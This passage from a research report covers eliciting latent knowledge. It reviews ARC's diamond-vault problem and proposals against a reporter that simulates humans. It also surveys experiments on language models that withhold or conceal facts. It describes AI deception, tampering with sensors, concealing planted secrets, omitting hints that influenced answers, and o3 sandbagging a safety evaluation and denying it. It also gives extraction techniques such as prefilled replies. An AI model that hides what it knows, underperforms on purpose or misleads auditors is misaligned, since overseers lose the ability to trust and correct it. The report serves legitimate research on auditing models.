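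Changing the input requires access only to the system's outputs. Its advantage over the original is that the reporter can't leave itself a note, because the auditor writes the change, runs the system afresh and compares the answers. But it loses the original's main strength, because the auditor must know an input that leads to a theft the footage doesn't show in order to create one. That is the same as planting a trick, which the diligent human simulator can find.

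Asking the reporter, "Suppose the diamond were gone. What would follow?" would be easier, but a human simulator can reason from the stated assumption as a person would, without needing a hidden note. The auditor learns more from the predictor's forecasts. For example, the auditor can change the opening footage so that the pedestal is visibly empty before the suspicious part of the plan begins. If the predictor still forecasts footage of a diamond, the later picture doesn't depend on the diamond. This exposes the recording without relying on the reporter, although it doesn't reveal whether the thief took the diamond under the original plan.

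The wording of the question also matters. In Demski's example, a predictor has seen someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. If someone did hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because its information would be the same. But if it learned that the last domino had stayed up, it should doubt that the row was intact. "Suppose you learned that the diamond was gone" and "suppose someone removed the diamond" differ in the same way. If tampering has a probability of 0.1 and nine out of ten thefts involve it, a model could reasonably give tampering a probability of 0.9 in answer to the first question and 0.1 in answer to the second. An auditor who confused the two questions would mistake these answers for incoherence.

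### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for proposing to train a sequence of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. Developers would penalise the difference between each reporter and the next. Direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions about the first, weak predictor. For each later predictor, a small update to the honest reporter should then incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a human simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest.

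ARC objects that a predictor can acquire a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by modeling moving objects and later add a model of individual cells, averaging the two forecasts. The new model may have very little weight at first, so the predictor changes smoothly, but the direct translator suddenly needs a second dictionary. If that dictionary is more complex than a human simulator, adding a simulator for the new part is simpler. The result may be a reporter that honestly reports some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

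An auditor who questions old versions of a system and looks for sudden changes in their answers could miss a gradual one. Suppose direct translation gives a 0.90 probability that the diamond is gone, human simulation gives 0.05, and each new version moves another 1% of the weight from the first to the second. Each version's answer is only 0.0085 lower than the one before, but after 100 versions it has fallen to 0.05. The counterexample therefore still works, and the smooth change could even falsely reassure the auditor. Comparing each version's answers with its forecasts for the scale would be better, since a growing gap would reveal the change.

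### Looking for a model of the human

Other entrants proposed detecting the human simulator by looking for a model of human reasoning inside it. Developers could train another network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, or measure how much the reporter would have to be changed to make such predictions itself. To distinguish a human simulator from a good reporter, they could test predictions of what people answer when they are unsure, or of how unsure people think they are.

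These tests can fail if a human simulator's workings are so obfuscated that adapting it to another task is harder than building a model of people from scratch. Finding a human model also wouldn't prove that the reporter is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues observe that the predictor itself needs a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter trained together with it would almost inevitably be able to reuse that model. An honest reporter might therefore have access to a human model without using it to answer.

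An auditor can look for human mistakes in the answers instead. If people regularly misjudge distances in a certain kind of picture, the auditor can test whether the reporter makes the same errors on objects whose distances are known. Unlike the original proposal, this test can work even if a simulator hides its workings, because it still gives the answers a person would give. The test doesn't detect the diligent human simulator, and the auditor still has to know the correct answers.

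### After the penalties

In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train a varied set of reporters using many different combinations of these penalties. For a more complete solution, they were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers fit together. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A direct translator's answers would show this pattern because the predictor contains the relationship, perhaps as a strong connection between two neurons, while a human simulator's answers would show it because the simulator constructs a story that people find consistent. The two reporters could give identical answers, so telling them apart requires access to the model's internals.

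The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example again and tries to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond stays from those in which it only appears to stay. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the general aim as detecting that a case is unusual without understanding all of the model's reasoning. Checking for unusual outputs would miss successful tampering, because the footage looks normal. Access to the model's internals doesn't help in another case the Alignment Research Center describes, where the predictor itself can't distinguish a real scene from tampered sensors.

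The table compares the proposals. Its last two columns are this report's own judgements, except that ARC discussed hiding parts of the input, and the idea of changing the input came up in the online discussion.

| Proposal | Access needed | Nearest output-only substitute | Does the counterexample still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | Reporter's parameters | See how simple a model can predict the answers | Yes, and the bias towards the human simulator is worse |
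| Penalise computation time | Reporter's computation on each question | Response time | Yes, with added noise |
| Penalise reading late-computed variables | Activations read and the order of computation | Give only the start of the plan | Yes, unless the auditor already knows about the tampering |
| Penalise working with many predictors | Predictor's parameters and a search for alternatives | Compare complete systems | The trick is unnecessary, because agreement proves little |
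| Reward sensitivity to the predictor's state | Predictor's activations | Compare plans with the same footage but different scale forecasts | No for random answers, but a simulator that uses the scale passes |
| Require continuity | Distances between activations | Make small changes to the plan | Partly, because real events can also change suddenly |
| Limit the activations used | Choice of activations | Hide parts of the input | Yes, in a modified form |
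| Compress the predictor's state | Predictor's activations | Ask for a short summary | Yes |
| Intervene through the reporter | Ability to change activations and rerun the predictor | Change the input, or ask what would follow | Hidden notes no longer work if the auditor changes the input, but the auditor must know a suitable trick |
| Train a sequence of reporters | Parameters of successive reporters | Compare the answers of successive versions | Yes, because a gradual change can hide the switch |
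| Detect a human model | Reporter's activations or structure | Test for known human mistakes | Obfuscation no longer helps, but a diligent simulator passes |

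## Experiments on language models that use knowledge they do not report

Researchers have tested language models in cases where they can confirm that the model knows a particular fact, either because they put the fact into the model themselves or because they have independent evidence that it is there. They ask the model for the fact directly, then give it a task that depends on that fact and see whether its performance shows that it knows it.

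A language model forecasts, answers and acts through the same weights, whereas ARC's system has a separate predictor and reporter. The model's conversational forecasts aren't special evidence of what it knows, as the predictor's are, so when its answers and behaviour disagree, either could be the worse guide. But training may have taught the model to withhold a fact only when it writes as an assistant, so a questioner might learn the fact by having it write in another role.

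### Secrets planted by training

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while answering that they didn't have it. In one case the fact was the user's gender, and the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 500 first-person questions whose best answers depend on gender. For example, when a user asks how much iron to take each day, the training answer is 18 mg in the female version and 8 mg in the male one. Another 150 examples taught the model to decline to state the user's gender when the user asked directly.

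The dependent task consisted of 400 questions with two options, one right for each gender. The original Gemma scored at about chance, while the trained versions scored about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the user's gender. Some of the questions are hardly indirect. For example, one asks which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. But a model couldn't answer the whole set with a narrow shortcut, such as always recommending more iron. The results are therefore fair evidence for the fourth premise, that the model uses the fact to reach its answers.

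The second premise, that the observable must discriminate, matters here too. An auditor, a smaller model, guessed the gender from a single exchange. When the user had asked about something where gender rarely matters, such as how to improve posture at a desk, the auditor was right 51.8% of the time, because the audited model's answers didn't depend on the knowledge of gender it contained.

Cywiński and colleagues planted two other kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another, based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction in its prompt but declines to reveal it. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. The table shows how well the auditor did after a direct question about each secret.

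| What the auditor received | User's gender (% correct) | Coded instruction (similarity score out of 100) | Secret word (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply | 50.5 | 13.4 | 1.1 |
| A reply whose opening words the auditor supplied | 95.5 | 95.9 | 4.3 |
| A continuation of the user's message | 97.7 | 96.8 | 7.2 |
| The best internal method for that secret | 87.0 | 52.2 | 4.1 |

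In the second row, the auditor starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and the model continues it. In the third row, the model writes the next message in the user's name. Both methods need only the model's outputs, though not every provider lets customers edit a conversation this way. The internal methods turn activations into likely words, or into descriptions of features that researchers have identified in the model.

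The output-only methods clearly did best on two of the secrets. No method did well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it in English. Asking for it in another language helped. Cywiński and colleagues say the internal methods did worse because a model can decline a question without using its secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it. When the model had to use the word to give hints, the best internal method raised the auditor's success from 42% to 85%. An auditor with internal access should therefore read the activations while the model does a task that requires the secret.

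Planted knowledge can be easier to find than knowledge acquired in ordinary training. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Gemma models without unrelated conversations. The activations were then constantly biased towards the secret, which made the internal methods look unrealistically good. For the final versions, they used ten times as much unrelated material as secret material. They still warn that a secret that emerges from longer and more varied training may be more spread out inside the model and harder to extract.

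### Knowledge that developers trained models to withhold

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models from Chinese developers instead of planting secret knowledge in a model themselves. The developers train these models to censor subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must contain at least some of the facts.

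The test had 90 questions on 12 subjects. For each question, the researchers collected facts that GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, had mentioned repeatedly and another model had checked. This gave them more than 1,500 facts. They then took ten answers per question from each censored model. Before any further training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's ten answers together included 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers to unrelated questions, they included 73%. That training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have had these facts.

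Two output-only methods also worked well. One puts 16 accurate answers to other questions in the prompt. The other drops the chat format and has the model continue a text in which a censored AI has just dodged the question and an unbiased one is about to answer it. Both methods also made three much more capable models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B, considerably more accurate. The first method may have little to do with honesty, because filling the prompt with random unrelated conversations helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their most successful methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information.

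Having the model continue the user's message worked best for uncovering planted secrets, but it produced less honest answers from both Qwen3 models than asking directly did. One model usually stopped after a few words, and the other tended to finish the user's message and then write another censored reply. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that works on planted secrets will also work on a real model.

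For the dependent task, Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The censored models judged the answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, even though they had produced the falsehoods themselves. Asking a model to confess to inaccuracy was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

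A model could pass this task by recognising the official tone of a censored answer without knowing what really happened. Tests with probes, trained on the model's activations, make that less likely. The researchers trained the probes on identical statements, such as one about the blue whale, that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, so the probes couldn't rely on the statements' wording. They still identified false answers on censored subjects, nearly as well as self-judgement did in the smaller Qwen3 model and less well in the larger one.

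These results give reason to doubt the first premise, that the output is the best the model can produce, because an ordinary answer can be far worse than one the model could have given. The researchers also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so they might never have noticed a fact that a model suppressed every time.

Removing suppression would not by itself solve ARC's problem. The censored models learned about Tiananmen Square from text, in human concepts, and also learned to withhold that knowledge. A human simulator has no such knowledge to withhold. If someone asked it to write as an unbiased AI, it could still compute what an unbiased person would conclude from the footage.

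### Facts that reach tasks several steps away

If the vault's AI believes that the diamond is gone, the belief should affect more than its answers about the diamond. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by implanting false facts and looking for their consequences. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried 24 false facts on Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with it, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents in which it was true.

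They then set three kinds of task:

- In practical tasks, the fact mattered but wasn't the subject. For instance, the model had to write code for a smart oven.
- Questions about consequences never mentioned the fact. One asked about temperature safety rules in commercial kitchens.
- Rough estimates depended on it at several removes, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, which wear out faster at higher temperatures.

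Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, leaving out ambiguous responses. Both the prompt and the invented documents affected all three kinds of task, while direct editing mostly failed. In one case, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. This suggests that a latent fact may be detectable through its effects on distantly related answers.

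But the prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told models to answer from first principles, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept the fact unless it was absurd. So a model can use a fact consistently in distantly related tasks because its instructions imply it, without believing it. An auditor who wants evidence of belief should keep the suspected fact out of the prompt and challenge the model's conclusions.

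Reading the activations didn't remove this difficulty. Standard probes for truth classified most of the falsehoods as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. A stricter test, on a smaller model with 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths, looked for any direction in the activations that separated false statements from true ones. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from documents. Even where it succeeded, it may not have detected disbelief, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probe detected this.

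A model's belief may also vary from task to task. After training on documents about a false law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Someone who tested the model on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Slocum and colleagues also show why the second premise needs a comparison. For some recent events, even the unedited model favoured the invented version, because the real events had been surprising. For these events, agreement with the invented version was therefore weak evidence that implanting had worked. An auditor needs to know how often a model without the latent fact would behave the same way.

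### Hints that reasoning models leave out of their answers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Experimenters can test whether it reports what influenced it by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong option, and checking whether the model picks that option and mentions the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models chose the hinted option instead of the right one. Someone reading only the final answers would have missed more than half of the hint-influenced reasoning. In 11.8% of cases, the models didn't mention the hint in either the reasoning or the final answer.

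Where models mentioned the hint depended on the kind of hint. When it appealed to a professor's authority, models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of the cases. With two other kinds, which Young labels consistency and unethical hints, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 72.2% and 62.7% of the cases. The differences between models were even larger. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

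Counts like these depend on how researchers detect a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers, but these figures come from keyword matching and are only indicative. In the same paper, two automatic methods for judging whether models acknowledged hints gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A model can also choose the hinted option through an ordinary mistake, so the hint may have had no effect in some of the cases where the model never mentioned it.

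*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) controls the cause more directly by inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning. The sentence is an instruction to leave out something the model would normally include, such as Einstein, with a reason for doing so. Some reasons are mild and others are outrageous, such as a declared hatred of humans. The experimenter then knows which reason was available to the model and can compare it with the explanation the model gives.

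Not mentioning a hint is weaker evidence of concealment than denying a fact, because a chemistry question doesn't require the model to say where its answer came from. The experimenter can also see the hint, so it isn't a latent fact for them. These experiments are more useful as a test of the fourth premise, which fails here. The model used the hint as a shortcut, so anyone who took the chosen option as evidence of what it believed about chemistry would be misled. Final answers often didn't reveal the shortcut, though the reasoning usually did. An auditor without the reasoning could still find the hint's effect by removing the hint and asking again.

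### Stated probabilities and decisions

When a model states a probability and then makes a decision, both are evidence of what it knows. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for whether the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities lack.

Suppose the vault's AI gives a theft a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 plans. It sends a guard in 40 of them, and a later inspection finds the diamond missing in 24 of those 40 and in 6 of the other 60. The diamond is missing in 30 of the 100 cases, so the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But the AI could distinguish plans with a 60% rate of theft from plans with a 10% rate. Someone who forecasts thefts from the stated probability alone has an average Brier penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who also knows when the AI sent a guard has an average penalty of 0.4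 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15, which is about 29% lower.

If the stated probability contained everything the AI knew about the theft, its decision would give no further information about the theft. Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds for any agent whose choices approximately maximise expected utility, so the questioner doesn't need to know what the AI values. A second condition is that a higher stated probability should shift choices towards actions that are worth more if the event occurs.

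They applied the test to four medical tasks, including the diagnosis of heart disease and diabetes, with 200 patients in each. Four model versions gave a probability and, in a separate session, chose a diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information that the probability lacked. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15.2% for Llama-4 Scout, but only about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. In most combinations, choices changed in the right direction as the stated risk changed, but in one they clearly did not.

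Yamin and colleagues describe a decision that carries information about the diagnosis beyond the model's stated probability as a sign that the model knows more than it says. Random variation could explain at least part of this result. If a model reaches a slightly different opinion each time it considers a patient, its stated probability and its decision are two separate noisy measurements. Together they predict the diagnosis better than one alone, even if the model reports honestly each time.

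In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. An auditor who asks about the diamond in one session and the scale in another may therefore find a gap between the answers only because the model reasoned differently in each. The auditor can reduce this gap, while keeping the sessions separate, by copying the same initial reasoning into both.

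Smolin and Wilder's main experiment tests whether one number can explain many decisions. They used nine models and three subjects: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per subject, a model answered 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers assumed that a hidden degree of belief z lay behind all the answers to a case, and that the chance of taking an action followed

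log-odds(action) = α + β · log-odds(z).

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The values of α and β depend on the model and the question. The researchers inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. Predictions from a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the performance of predictions from all the other answers. The weaker models' decisions were harder to predict, and their stated probabilities summarised their behaviour less well.

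The models had no evident reason to hide anything in these tasks, which limits what the results show about concealment. But the results are a useful baseline for judging a gap between the knowledge a model uses and the knowledge it reports on a sensitive question.

Some of the decisions were bets. A bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). Suppose the vault's AI says there is a 0.5 probability that the diamond is gone, while the scale forecast implies 0.89. The owner offers a bet that wins four points if the diamond is present. The break-even probability is 0.2, so an AI that believed the probability of the diamond being present was 0.5 would accept, while one that believed it was 0.11 would refuse. A bet that wins nine points would not distinguish between them, because both would accept.

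The wording of the question can spoil this test. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a bet, as a probability threshold and as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error. Weaker models often required a higher probability before they would take the bet, so a refusal might show only a reluctance to bet. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest model. The third premise can also fail, then, because the questioner has assumed the wrong threshold.

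*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Pal and colleagues that models with well-calibrated probabilities don't necessarily act on them consistently. It also cites a finding that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. An AI that dislikes false alarms could therefore accept the bet on the diamond even if it thought a theft likely. To find out what threshold the AI uses, the auditor should offer the same bet on plans where the diamond's whereabouts are obvious.

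### When the model answers that it cannot tell

A simple way to test whether a model knows more than it reports is to remove the option to say it doesn't know. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", then asked them again without that option. The models were right around 66% of the time on average, compared with about 50% if they had known nothing.

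How much knowledge this represents depends on how it was spread across the questions. If the models knew some answers for certain and guessed the rest, they knew about 32%, because 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. If they had only a slight leaning on every question, "Unknown" would often have been a reasonable answer. Their explanations for abstaining were less reasonable, because when the researchers asked for a reason, the models said the questions were unanswerable in 94.6–100% of cases and almost never cited their own inability.

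Of these experiments, this one most resembles the case of a vault AI that answers "I cannot tell" while its forecasts imply a theft. It shows that a model can have usable information even when it says it is uncertain. It doesn't establish whether the model says so strategically, out of habitual caution, or because it didn't draw on what it knew until it had to choose.

Yamin and colleagues also let their models defer instead of making a diagnosis, then asked what diagnosis each would give if it had to choose. An auditor could do the same in the vault by asking the AI to choose between "safe" and "gone" after each "I cannot tell", and later checking its choices against inspections. If the AI were right much more often than it would be by always giving the more common answer, that would show it had information. Each answer would still be weak evidence about the plan it concerned.

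The opposite error is to mistake willingness to answer for knowledge. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher after a fixed period, a question close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search for more information or decline because nobody could know. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when shown only the question, and 54.0% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The models differed widely, with four never answering under any panel and three answering regardless.

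The panel's contents hardly affected how often the models answered. In a separate comparison, they answered 24.5% of the time without a panel, 37.6% with real data and 36.8% when Aggarwal had made up the whole panel. The models also did not become much more confident about the price as the evidence became more impressive. The probabilities they gave barely changed, and most were close to 50%. If only those at least 15 points away from 50% counted as answers, the 54.0% would fall to 7.5%.

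A vault owner could run into the same problem by pasting pages of sensor readings into the question. The AI might stop answering "I cannot tell" and give a probability, even though the readings contained no information about the diamond. The owner would catch this by forcing the AI to choose on some events that are unpredictable, because its choices should be right no more often than chance.

### Models that may recognise a test

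Most of these experiments assume that the model does as well as it can on the task that depends on the unreported knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case from Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which OpenAI's o3 model strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it when asked. A model that underperformed this way in an audit would appear to lack the knowledge. It could also make its stated probabilities agree with its decisions, and Yamin and colleagues concede that their test wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

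Good performance is therefore more informative than bad performance. A model can fail on purpose, but it can't keep choosing correctly between answers that depend on a fact unless it has the fact or something correlated with it. If the auditor has excluded the likely shortcuts, success on such a task is good evidence even if the model knew it was being tested. Failure is weak evidence of ignorance unless the model had a reason to succeed. The auditor can make deliberate failure less likely by taking tasks from the model's ordinary work, where failing has a downside for the model and an audit is harder to recognise.
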